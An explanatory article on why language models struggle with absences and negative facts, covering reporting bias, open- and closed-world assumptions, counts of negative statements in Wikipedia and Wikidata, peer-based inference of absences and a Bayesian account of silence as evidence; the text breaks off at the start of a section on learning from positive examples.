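# Why language models struggle to represent absences and negative facts

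## Negative facts and the argument that text leaves them out

A negative fact is a truth about what is not the case, such as that a certain town has no swimming pool or that a famous physicist never won the Nobel Prize. People learn many such facts by looking around them. A language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue or answer a piece of text, depends mostly on what people wrote, and people seldom write down what a place or a person lacks. According to one explanation of language models' errors, this omission makes them lean towards treating services, features and events as real when they are not. *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) makes a version of this argument for everyday knowledge, such as the fact that lions do not live in the ocean.

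If a visitor to a small town with no swimming pool asks a chatbot when the pool opens, and the chatbot says it opens at nine on weekdays, the chatbot has made a false affirmation. It has treated something as existing or true when it isn't. The opposite error is a false denial, such as telling a visitor to the next town that it has no pool when it has one. A model can also decline to answer or say it does not know, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining would be better than inventing opening hours, but the visitor would learn more from being told that there is no pool.

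### Four cases of absence

An absence is the lack of a thing, a property or an event, whether or not any text mentions it. Negation is the use of words or prefixes such as "not", "no", "never" or "un-" to deny something. The town's missing pool leads to several kinds of absence, and a model can handle some but fail on others.

One kind of negative fact is a denied property, such as "The town does not offer swimming lessons." The town and swimming lessons both exist, but the relation between them does not hold. In *Machine Knowledge*, a 2021 survey of knowledge bases (large collections of machine-readable facts), Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues write such facts with a single negation sign, as in ¬wonPrize(Elvis Presley, Academy Award). The fact about the town would be ¬offers(town, swimming lessons).

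Now suppose the visitor asks who manages the pool. Nobody holds that post, so the set of correct answers is empty. The survey's example is that Angela Merkel has no children, or ¬∃O: hasChild(Angela Merkel, O), which reads "there is no O such that O is a child of Merkel". This claim is stronger than a denied property because it rules out every candidate at once. It matters for any system that ranks possible answers, because the system will always rank some name first unless it can recognise that the set of correct answers is empty.

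The visitor's original question fails for a different reason, which is that the pool does not exist. A knowledge base can record "no value" for the town's pool manager because the town has an entry. The pool has no entry, so there is nowhere to put a note about its opening hours.

Finally, an item can be missing from a document. The council's leaflet gives hours for the library, the gym and the tennis courts, but has no entry for a pool. That is a fact about the leaflet, and it would still be true if the town had a pool and the printer had left out the entry.

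These cases require three abilities that people often confuse. The first is understanding negation, as when a model correctly interprets "the town has no pool". The second is answering correctly without being given that sentence, which requires the model to have already learned of the absence. The third is noticing that the leaflet doesn't mention a pool, which requires some idea of what the leaflet might have contained. A model could interpret "no pool" correctly and still invent opening hours because it never encountered the sentence.

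### What a model learns and what it reads

Developers begin with pretraining. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over huge amounts of text. Later stages of training turn the resulting predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

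Nothing in pretraining marks a statement as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says the model "sees only positive examples of fluent language". After the words "the pool opens at", for example, writers almost always put a time of day, because they write those words about pools that exist. A model that has learned this pattern well is therefore likely to supply a time for any town, even one without a pool.

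A language model trained on error-free text would still make some errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate when generating statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when telling valid statements from invalid ones. In a simplified setting, they also prove that the rate of false answers is at least about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. The fact that a particular small town has no pool seems more like a birthday than a capital. The town's size gives a hint, but no general rule determines whether it has a pool, and the text may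 never mention that it lacks one.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, with no document supplied. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) describes large enough models as able to "function as knowledge bases", and the comparison is useful up to a point. Someone who looks up a town in a knowledge base can find an empty field, but a model's weights contain no such field. They yield probabilities for the next word whatever the question, and some word is always the most probable.

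In retrieval-augmented generation, by contrast, a search step finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. One simple prompt template in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) consists of an instruction to answer the question, the retrieved text under the label "Additional Information", and then the question. If the retrieved text is the council's leaflet, the model no longer needs to have learned anything about the town. It can still go wrong by misreading the leaflet or by filling the gap with its parametric knowledge of other towns.

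### Reporting bias and two ways to treat silence

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things are true and how often people write them down. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used the term to challenge a common assumption in research on extracting knowledge from text, that frequency in writing reflects frequency in the world. One program extracted the fact that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the fact that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text, "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to people leaving out what their audience already knows or can infer, and dwelling on what their audience will find interesting.

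Writers leave out what readers expect, including things that are present or that happen, so reporting bias does not by itself favour presence over absence. They rarely mention that someone has a spleen or arrived on time, but they do report surprising absences. Gordon and Van Durme point to phrases such as "a man with one leg" and "the tree had no branches". Guests will probably complain in reviews if a resort hotel has no pool, but no one remarks that a village has none.

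Text leaves out most negative facts because there are so many of them. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, call the set of true negative statements "quasi-infinite". For example, Stephen Hawking studied at four institutions, which leaves thousands where he did not. A town without a pool may also lack an opera house and a cable car. Writers could never list all these absences, and most interest nobody, so even the few that someone will later ask about mostly go unwritten.

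Database researchers have two standard rules for interpreting statements missing from a record. The closed-world assumption treats the record as containing every true statement about its domain, so anything missing is false, while the open-world assumption treats anything missing as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small set of facts about Marie Curie that doesn't include Australian citizenship. When asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown".

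Neither the open-world rule nor the closed-world rule works for every source. The open-world rule treats unrecorded facts as unknown, so a system that uses only this rule over a record of positive statements can never answer "no". The closed-world rule treats unrecorded facts as false, so the same system would wrongly answer "no" whenever the record omits a true fact. The closed-world rule suits a council's register of its own buildings, and the open-world rule suits a traveller's blog, although if a source would normally mention a pool, the lack of a mention is some evidence that there is none. Web text reaches a language model without labels showing which rule suits each page, and next-word prediction does not by itself teach the model which pages are complete.

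### The argument in four links

The argument is that text rarely states absences, that training on such text makes a model overestimate how likely things are to be present, that the model therefore makes false affirmations, and that an explicit denial does not reliably correct them. Each step is an empirical claim that could be wrong independently of the others.

The argument starts from the claim that text rarely states absences. Razniewski and colleagues report that attempts to mine noteworthy negative facts from long texts have produced little. Negative sentences in newspapers and blogs mostly concern things people did not do or say, and encyclopedias contain mostly positive statements. This step of the argument would fail if a count showed that writers record absences about as often as readers have cause to ask about them, or if text conveyed the same information in another form. For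 example, "The nearest pool is twelve miles away" makes it almost certain that the place a visitor is asking about has no pool, but a count of negations would miss it.

The step from text to probabilities is less secure. It would fail if a model's probabilities matched the world where the text does not, for example if the model gave a small town about the right chance of having a pool. The nearest evidence is about colours and events, and it is mixed. *The World of an Octopus* found that models' failures to recover the colours of objects correlated with reporting bias about those objects. A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

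*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) raises a more direct difficulty. Impossible events are nearly absent from training text, and the models correctly assigned them low likelihoods, so absence from the text can lower a probability. To explain why a model would assign a high probability to a pool in this town when the text doesn't mention one, the argument must also assume that the model generalizes from similar towns that do have pools. That assumption is plausible and testable.

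The argument's next step is that the skewed probabilities cause the false affirmations. This may not follow, since later training might teach a model to check whether a thing exists before describing it. The argument predicts more false affirmations than false denials, so equal rates under comparable conditions would contradict it. Researchers could test the cause more directly by adding the missing denials to the training text. If false affirmations stayed as common as before for absences the added denials didn't cover, scarcity in the text would look like a poor explanation.

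The last step in the argument is the claim that models follow a written denial less reliably than an affirmation. A fair test would put the sentence "the town has no swimming pool" in the leaflet, or in a page of the training text, and compare its effect with that of an affirmation in the same position, such as "the pool opens at nine". If the denial affects the model's answer as reliably as the affirmation does, this claim is false, and supplying the missing fact would easily solve the visitor's problem. The claim is fairly independent of the rest of the argument, because a model might ignore denials even if its training text had been full of them.

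### Rival explanations

A model could also make the same errors because it processes "not" badly, treating "the town has no pool" much as it treats "the town has a pool". *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* found that three older open models, LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2, often produced falsehoods on all four of its negation tasks. If this is the cause, adding more denials to the training text would help little.

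Training may instead reward guessing, because most tests of models score both abstentions and wrong answers as zero. In OpenAI's figures for one set of factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Counting only right answers would rank o4-mini higher. But guessing would produce errors of every sort, including false denials, so it alone does not explain why models lean towards saying that something is present.

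The fault may also lie in questions that presuppose, or take for granted, that something exists. "When does the pool open?" presupposes a pool through the definite description "the pool". *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) lists definite descriptions among the expressions that trigger presuppositions. "Who is the king of France now?", an example in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), works the same way. Wording can have a large effect. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B at its medium reasoning setting fell from 78.8% at the lowest level of presupposition to 29.6% at the highest. Asking "Does the town have a pool?" removes the presupposition, and if the error also disappears, it owes much to the wording.

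Answer formats can also skew results towards yes or no. Chen and colleagues tested the same negative facts by asking yes-or-no questions and by asking for a true sentence written from keywords such as "lion", "located at" and "ocean". With two worked examples in the prompt, one version of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, correctly answered "no" to 86.1% of the questions but included the necessary negation in only 48.7% of its sentences.

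## How often text and knowledge bases record absences

Testing whether text rarely states absences requires knowing how often a thing is absent and how often someone writes that it is. A large collection of text gives a fair estimate of how often people write about an absence, but how often the absence occurs is usually unknown. Gordon and Van Durme concede that without real-world frequencies they can demonstrate reporting bias but cannot say how widespread it is, so they picked cases where the true frequency is obvious or official statistics exist.

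### Rare events and routine ones

In a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times, although everybody breathes and blinks and very few people commit murder. Crashes show a similar mismatch. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles, yet plane crashes appear in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. That is roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash, fewer than three per motorcycle crash and less than half a mention per car crash. These ratios are crude because the web text also covers other countries and years, but that could hardly account for such a large gap.

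One of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons comes close to a negative fact. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, so "she did not win" is true at least as often as "she won". Yet "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. People may avoid "lost" because it is hurtful, so the researchers also counted neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race", and found 22,512 uses. Someone who learned about racing only from these phrases would conclude that most entrants win.

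### Negation is common

Words like "not" are common in text, even if text mostly leaves out what is not the case. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) report that between 22.6% and 29.9% of sentences in online reviews, conversations and books contain a negation. They counted negations with a program that recognises "not", "no" and "never", words with negative prefixes or suffixes such as "impossible" and "careless", and verbs such as "deny" and "avoid".

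They focused on eight datasets that researchers use to train and test models on language tasks. They counted the sentences in each that contained a negation, then checked the negated examples by hand to see whether deleting the negation would change the correct answer. In CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, deleting it would change the answer to "Where would a person live if they wanted no neighbors?" but not to "The teacher doesn't tolerate noise during a test in their what?", since the answer is a classroom either way.

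| Dataset and task | Sentences with a negation | Negations that do not affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 14.5% | 45.1% |
| COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect) | 0.8% | none to examine |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 8.1% | 97.4% |
| STS-B (how similar two sentences are) | 7.1% | 95.6% |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 8.7% | 97.7% |
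| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 8.2% | 100% |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 26.2% | 100% |
| SST-2 (whether a film review is favourable) | 16.0% | 63% |

Only WSC, the pronoun dataset, has as many negations as ordinary English, and a system could ignore all of them and still answer correctly. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, did worse on examples where the negation mattered. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 0.47 out of 1 on those examples and 0.62 on the rest. Its score fell further on QNLI, from 0.92 to 0.67, but the negation mattered in only about 20 of the 852 negated examples, so that result is less reliable.

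These datasets are tiny compared with pretraining text, and their examples were often written specifically for them. They show that a model could do well on the standard tests of the time even if "not" had little effect on its answers. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) suspect a similar problem in pretraining. BERT, a model from 2018, often gives the same completion whether or not a sentence contains "not", and they suspect that its pretraining included no examples in which adding or removing a negation changed what could sensibly come next. Counting negations cannot confirm this or rule it out, because a count doesn't show how they affect the text that follows.

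### From negations to absences

Even if a quarter of sentences contain a negation, not many of them necessarily say that a particular thing lacks a particular feature. "I don't know" and "not bad" both contain negations, for example. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) collected Wikipedia sentences containing any of 214 negative words, phrases and affixed forms. "Rather than" was the most frequent multi-word expression, at 31%, and "unable" was the most frequent affixed word, at 10%. Neither is well suited to stating an absence, such as a town having no pool.

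Even a sentence with a plain "not" may convey that something is present. Razniewski and colleagues found that the few negated sentences in encyclopedias tend to do this. In one of their examples, a family could not afford the school fees without a scholarship, which indicates that there was one. In another, Stephen Hawking was not initially successful academically, which implies that he succeeded later.

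Encyclopedias also use less negation than books or conversation. Tan and Blanco cite earlier counts that found negation in over 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversation, over 13% in biomedical papers and about 9% in Wikipedia, which is one of the more likely places to find a description of a small town's facilities.

*OPIEC* (Gashteovski, Wanner and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a direct count of negative facts. It used a program to extract triples from all of English Wikipedia as of June 2017. Each triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as ("Bell"; "is based in"; "L. A."). The program labelled each triple as positive or negative, depending on whether the sentence negated it. Of the 341 million triples, 5.3 million, or about 1.6%, were negative.

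Many of those triples are hard to use because the subject is "he" or the object is a long phrase. Gashteovski and colleagues therefore made a cleaner set of 104 million, in which the subject and object are both names or recognisable concepts. About 1.3% of these were negative. In a stricter set of 5.8 million, where both the subject and object link to Wikipedia articles, only about 10,000 triples, or roughly 0.2%, were negative. Part of the drop from 1.3% to 0.2% may come from editors' linking habits.

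These figures fit the claim that written absences are rare, but they measure it only indirectly. The negative triples include many things people did not do, which inflates the 1.6% as an estimate of how often missing features are recorded. But "the town lacks a pool" might well be extracted as a positive triple with "lacks" as its relation, which would make the estimate too low. The 1.6% is also not directly comparable with the 9% of Wikipedia sentences that contain a negation, because one sentence can produce several triples.

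A bigger problem is that researchers can't measure reporting bias by counting text alone. A better test would start with a few thousand towns whose facilities are listed in official registers. For each facility, researchers would count how often text about towns that have it mentions it, and how often text about towns that lack it mentions its absence. They could then compare both rates with the questions people ask.

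### Counts in knowledge bases

Absences are easier to count in knowledge bases than in text because every statement there has the same form. Knowledge bases are also an extreme case because their designers set out to store only positive statements, as Weikum and colleagues explain. A few knowledge bases also store some negative statements.

Wikidata's volunteer editors can enter one of two special markers in place of an ordinary value. *Leveraging Wikidata's edit history in knowledge graph refinement tasks* (2022) explains that "somevalue" means a value exists but is unknown, while "novalue" means there isn't one, as with Angela Merkel's children. In a revised version of *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020), Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues reported 135,000 "novalue" statements as of August 2021. The properties "country" and "follows" accounted for 53% of them. Editors had used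 the marker for "country" almost entirely on geographic features in Antarctica, and for "follows" to show that a work is not a sequel.

The 2023 survey by Razniewski and colleagues gives a much lower total of 20,600 and does not explain the difference, even though the two works share authors. Such statements are rare by either count. Wikidata has more than 100 million items, so even the higher total is less than one such statement for every 700 items.

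Wikidata also has a handful of relations with a negative meaning. By far the most common is "different from", with 827,000 statements, but it is only there to keep readers from confusing two entries. The relations that record a lack are "does not have part" (535 statements), "does not have quality" (422), "does not have effect" (36) and "does not have cause" (13). A hotel's lack of a pool would probably go under "does not have part". These four relations have only 1,006 statements in all of Wikidata.

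Deleted statements can reveal negative facts, but they rarely did in the Wikidata edits that Arnaout and colleagues studied. They looked at nearly half a million statements about people that disappeared between January 2017 and January 2018. In a sample of 1,000, over 82% disappeared because editors reworded or reorganised the entries, and another 15% were back a year later. The remaining 3% were real negations, mostly uninteresting ones such as corrected birth dates.

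Commonsense knowledge bases, which hold general facts about everyday things, are a little better at recording absences. ConceptNet pairs six of its main relations with negative counterparts, such as "NotCapableOf" and "NotHasA", yet Razniewski and colleagues report that less than 2% of its knowledge is negative. Much of that is uninteresting, such as the fact that a tree cannot walk. Quasimodo, which marks each of its statements as positive or negative, contains 351,000 negative ones.

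All these totals depend on what designers provided for and what volunteers entered, so they are weak evidence about how people write. They matter more to anyone trying to fix the problem, because they show that there is no large store of ready-made negative facts to add to a model's training text.

### Why people deny what someone might expect

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. A denial is informative when the listener might otherwise believe the opposite. For example, "The village has no pool" is useful to a family that has packed swimming costumes, but it would be an odd first sentence for a guidebook entry.

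Gordon and Van Durme use denials as evidence of what is normal. From "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", a system can infer that dropped glasses often break. From "I hadn't slept in days", it can infer that people normally sleep at least once a day. A model that generalised in the same way from "this hotel has no pool" would learn that this hotel lacks a pool, but it would also reasonably become more confident that other hotels have one.

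People's expectations of a thing depend on what similar things are like. Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize in Physics or an Academy Award, but only the missing Nobel is noteworthy, because other famous physicists have won one. Arnaout and colleagues use such comparisons to infer which negative facts are noteworthy. Expectations also change over time. Leonardo DiCaprio's lack of an Oscar was noteworthy until he won one in 2016.

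However, people don't report every surprising fact. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a scratch on someone's left bicep is unusual but too trivial to mention. Some negative facts, such as that people cannot walk through walls, are so basic that almost nobody writes them down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines similar omissions in photo captions.

This habit leaves some absences recorded much less often than others, as a made-up example shows. Suppose writers mention every pool. Of 1,000 resort hotels, 900 have pools, and reviewers complain about the lack of one at half of the other 100. Of 1,000 villages, 20 have pools, and writers mention the lack of one in only 5 of the other 980. Counting only explicit statements would give 900 hotels with pools and 50 without, or 95% with pools, close to the true 90%. The same count for villages would give 20 with and 5 without, or 80%,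 when the true share is 2%.

In general, let *p* be the true share of places that have the feature, *a* the chance that writers mention it where it exists, and *d* the chance that they mention its absence where it doesn't. The share that a reader would get from explicit statements is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

This is higher than *p* whenever *a* is greater than *d* and the feature is present in some cases but not all. The error can be very large where absence is normal, because *d* is smallest there. So reporting bias can favour presence very strongly for pools in villages and hardly at all for pools in resort hotels, even though writers follow the same maxim in both cases.

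### Writing that does record absences

Writers record absences when their readers need to know about them. A doctor's notes may list "no fever, no chest pain" because the absence of a symptom helps to rule out an illness. A guide for wheelchair users lists the stations that have no lift. Clinical trials have exclusion criteria, such as a history of stroke or a current pregnancy, but these specify what must be absent from anyone who joins and don't record whether a particular patient has had a stroke.

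Arnaout and colleagues write that the difference between absent and unknown matters in fields such as medicine, where knowing that two substances do not react is very different from not knowing whether they do. The medical knowledge base Knowlife accordingly has relations such as "is not caused by" and "is not healed by".

The share of negated sentences is a poor guide to which kinds of writing record absences. In the counts that Tan and Blanco cite, negated sentences are about half as common in biomedical papers as in books, yet a paper reporting that a drug had no effect records an absence far more directly than most negations in a novel's dialogue. Counting absences also requires checking what each negation applies to. In a sentence cited by Arnaout and colleagues, an examination "could not be performed due to the Aphasia". The negation applies to the examination, and the patient does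 have aphasia, a loss of language. A program that only looked for "not" near the name of a disorder would wrongly record that the patient did not have it.

If missing denials cause models to make false affirmations, then, other things being equal, models should make fewer such errors about subjects where writers routinely record absences, such as common symptoms, than about subjects where they rarely do, such as village amenities.

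### From counts to trained models

Language models do not always reproduce the skew in how often their training text mentions something. The clearest evidence comes from two studies of colour, which writers leave out when it is obvious. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", according to *The World of an Octopus*. A colour word comes before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

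To test how this affects models, the 2021 study asked people to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours, then compared the ratings with the predictions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all small by later standards. For objects with one typical colour, the models' predictions correlated more closely with the counts from books (0.63 on average) than with people's ratings (0.40). On average, the models were about 5% further from people's ratings than the counts were, which means they amplified the bias in the text.

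Within a year, Liu and colleagues got different results when they tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same objects. Picking the colour that most often precedes an object's name in the books gives the right answer for 43.9% of the single-colour objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest version of GPT-3 got 19.7% right and the largest 82.3%. Across all the objects, the largest version's answers correlated more strongly with human judgments (0.62) than with the book counts (0.56), while the second-largest version's correlated more strongly with the counts (0.57) than with human judgments (0.47).

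Liu and colleagues caution that the books were not the models' training text and that their counts covered only colour words directly before an object's name. A larger model might have picked up typical colours from longer passages, or learned that a sentence beginning "most bananas" is better evidence than a passing mention of a green one. Counts of explicit denials are similarly incomplete because they miss remarks that only imply an absence, such as a mention of where the nearest pool is.

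Both studies are several years old and neither is about absence, but they establish that a model can learn something true that people seldom write down. A model's probabilities therefore don't simply match how often text states a fact. It is less clear how much this helps a model judge whether a village has a swimming pool. Bananas appear in a vast number of sentences, many of which hint at their colour, and what a model learns from one banana applies to the next. A small village may appear in a few dozen sentences, none of them about swimming. The model then has to generalise from other villages, and the explicit statements about pools come mainly from villages that have one. Whether it guesses well depends on what it learns from all the villages where nobody mentioned a pool.

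## When silence is evidence of absence

If a page about a village never mentions a swimming pool, that is some evidence that the village has none. The evidence is stronger if the writer would have been likely to mention a pool had there been one.

Let *p* be the probability that a town has a pool before anyone reads about the town, and let *m* be the chance that one document about it mentions the pool if the pool exists. Assume that writers never mention pools that don't exist, and that each writer decides independently what to include. If the town has a pool, the chance that *n* documents all leave it out is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If the town has no pool, they are certain to leave it out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives

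P(present | *n* silent documents) = *p*(1 − *m*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *m*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

Suppose *p*, the initial probability that a place has a pool, is 0.3, and *m* is the chance that a document about the place would mention its pool if it had one. If *m* is 0.2, one silent document lowers the probability of a pool to about 0.26, and ten lower it to about 0.04. If *m* is 0.01, ten silent documents lower it only to about 0.28, and reaching 0.04 takes about 220. So silence is strong evidence about things that people often write about and weak evidence about obscure ones. Ten reviews of a resort hotel that don't mention a pool make it very unlikely that the hotel has one. Ten pages that name a village only in property listings and football results barely change the probability that the village has one. The same reasoning applies to whether a place exists at all, including places that researchers invent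 to test models, so a capital city that no document mentions almost certainly doesn't exist, but an unmentioned hamlet might.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the documents are independent. If all ten pages copied their text from one tourist listing, they count as a single document, and the probability is 0.26 instead of 0.04. The result also depends on the starting probability. In the made-up village example, a reader who counted only explicit statements would conclude that 80% of villages have pools, when the true share is 2%. With *m* at 0.2, ten silent documents lower a starting probability of 80% only to 30%, while they lower one of 2% to about 0.2%.

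### Estimating absences from mentions alone

A learner could in principle estimate both *p* and *m* from text that never states an absence. Suppose there are 1,000 towns with ten independent documents each, 300 of the towns have pools, and *m* is 0.2. On average, 268 towns will have at least one document that mentions a pool, and those towns will have 2.24 such documents each. From that average, the learner can infer that *m* is about 0.2, which means that about 11% of towns with pools will have no document that mentions one. It can therefore scale 268 up to 300 and conclude that 700 towns have no pool. It can't tell exactly which ones, because 32 of the 732 towns with no mention do have a pool, the same 4% as before.

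This calculation needs several documents per town. With only one, a common feature that writers seldom mention looks the same as a rare feature that they always mention, because how often a feature is mentioned depends only on the product of *p* and *m*. The calculation also assumes that *m* is the same everywhere. If writers mention city pools often and village pools hardly ever, the learner will see mostly city pools, overestimate *m* for villages and put too much weight on silence about village pools. It would then falsely deny that some villages have pools, which is the opposite of the error that reporting bias is supposed to cause.

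Next-word prediction doesn't require a model to make this calculation. A model can predict how often text mentions pools without distinguishing towns that have no pool from towns whose pools nobody wrote about. It might learn the distinction if that improved its predictions, but the formula shows only that the information can be in the text.

### Inferring absences from similar things

People can also get a starting probability from similar places. Arnaout and colleagues built a method called peer-based inference that does something like this with knowledge bases. It has three steps, followed by a ranking:

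1. Collect peers of the person or thing in question, for example people with the same occupation.
2. Count what share of the peers has each recorded property, such as a particular award.
3. Remove the properties that the person or thing also has. Each one left over becomes a candidate negative statement.

One of the paper's examples compares Brad Pitt with three other actors, Russell Crowe, Tom Hanks and Denzel Washington. All three have an entry for the Oscar for Best Actor, so the method keeps "Pitt has not won the Oscar for Best Actor" with a score of 1.0. One of the three has New Zealand citizenship, so it keeps "Pitt is not a citizen of New Zealand" with a score of 0.33. All three also have children, but so does Pitt, so the method drops that property. The full version uses a peer group for each of Pitt's nine occupations in Wikidata and gives each candidate statement its highest score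 from any group.

Just thirty peers produce about 1,500 candidates for Pitt, so the ranking matters. The ranking adds up several weighted scores. One is the share of peers with the property. Another is how well known the missing thing is, measured by Wikipedia page views, which puts the Oscar above a London critics' award. A classifier supplies another score by estimating how likely the person is to have the property, given what Wikipedia contains about them. For statements that someone has no value at all for a relation, such as no citizenship, the method replaces page views with how common the relation is in the knowledge base.

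A later version of the method orders the peers by time. Five of the six people who won lead acting Oscars in the three years before Olivia Colman won Best Actress were U.S. citizens, so it is noteworthy that she is not. The method also combines related negative statements. Given that Einstein did not study at MIT, Stanford or Harvard, it can propose that he studied at no U.S. university, then check this against the places where he did study.

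Razniewski and colleagues report a crowdsourced evaluation in which 81% of the basic method's negative statements were correct and 44% were noteworthy. For the ordered version, the figures were 91% and 54%. Absences can therefore be partly recovered from positive records, but about one in five of the basic method's negative statements was false.

Under the silence formula, such errors seem hard to avoid because an absence is most noteworthy when nearly all the peers have the thing, which is also when the starting probability is highest. If 90% of similar towns have a pool and the knowledge base records 95% of all pools, a town with no recorded pool still has a 31% chance of having one. If only 30% of similar towns have pools, the chance is 2%, but few people would find the absence worth mentioning.

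A language model also generalises from similar towns, but it doesn't necessarily take the third step of peer-based inference, which is to check whether this particular town has a pool on record before drawing a conclusion. Its weights contain no such record to check, so if pools are common in similar towns, the model may be more likely to say that this one has a pool.

### When to treat a record as complete

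Peer-based inference relies on treating parts of a knowledge base as complete. The local closed-world assumption generalizes this idea. A system treats unrecorded statements as false for relations or classes where it has reason to think the record is complete, and as unknown elsewhere. In the silence formula, this means setting *m* to 1 for those relations or classes, so a single missing entry lowers the probability that the statement is true to zero.

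In one common version, the system assumes that if a knowledge base lists at least one value of a relation for a person or thing, it lists them all. If the knowledge base listed any citizenship for Marie Curie but not Australian, the system would conclude that she was not Australian, but it would leave the question open if no citizenship were listed. Razniewski and colleagues call this rule the partial completeness assumption, and peer-based inference requires its candidates to satisfy it.

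The assumption fails when someone has filled in only part of a list. If a volunteer adds a town's library but not its pool, the system will conclude that the town has no pool. The assumption also doesn't help when the list is empty. A town with no facilities has nothing recorded, so the system will never conclude that it has no pool, even though that would be correct. The assumption therefore works best for things with long, well-kept entries, where silence was already good evidence of absence.

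Some absences follow from positive statements, without guessing whether the data is complete. Arnaout and colleagues point out that a person has only one birthplace, so someone born in France was not born in Italy. If a knowledge base records that a person has five children and names five, nobody else is that person's child.

Other systems try to learn such rules. AMIE looks for patterns that predict where a knowledge base is complete, and RuDiK learns rules such as "people born in Germany cannot be U.S. president." According to Arnaout and colleagues, RuDiK's rules produce far too many negative statements that are correct but uninformative. A more cautious version accepts a negative statement only if some other relation already connects the two things, but they say this is rarely true of interesting absences.

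### What cooperative speakers leave out

People also leave things out because they are obvious. They rarely mention having a spleen, and a learner that took this silence as evidence of absence would wrongly conclude that they don't have one. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under strict assumptions, this kind of omission is informative too. The result concerns entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so someone who has just said the first would have little reason to add the second.

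They model speakers who follow Grice's principles by choosing texts that give a listener as much information as possible for the least effort. If *x* and *y* are sentences, *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a speaker says *x* and then *y*, and *p*(*x*$) is the probability that the speaker says *x* and then stops. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$).

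The right-hand side measures how likely a speaker is to repeat *y* immediately after saying it, even though the repetition adds no information. If the left-hand side is equal, *y* is just as redundant after *x*. Someone who knew all these probabilities could therefore work out which sentences entail which without ever seeing a sentence labelled true or false.

The proof needs an ideal model that knows the exact probability of every text, including texts that hardly anyone writes. Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating these probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences for entailments between four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. According to a later correction, the equation can also hold for some rare pairs of sentences that almost contradict each other. This is a problem for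 learning about absences because the test can confuse something too obvious to say with something that is almost certainly false.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. The models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, but mostly in the wrong direction, with entailed sentences more likely to come next rather than less. In real text, the share of sentences entailed by the five before them ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. The researchers estimated that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such sentences at most about 0.001% of the time. Real writers, by contrast, repeat themselves for emphasis and sum up their arguments.

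These results suggest that real models can learn something about meaning from which sentences occur together. The models that predicted text better also generally did better on the broad tests. But the original proof applies only to speakers more disciplined than people are, and a model that treated every omission as such a speaker's choice would misread ordinary text.

### Learning from true statements alone

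In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), the learning theorist E. Mark Gold studied what a learner can work out if it sees only true examples. His examples were sentences of an unknown language, but his argument also works for facts.

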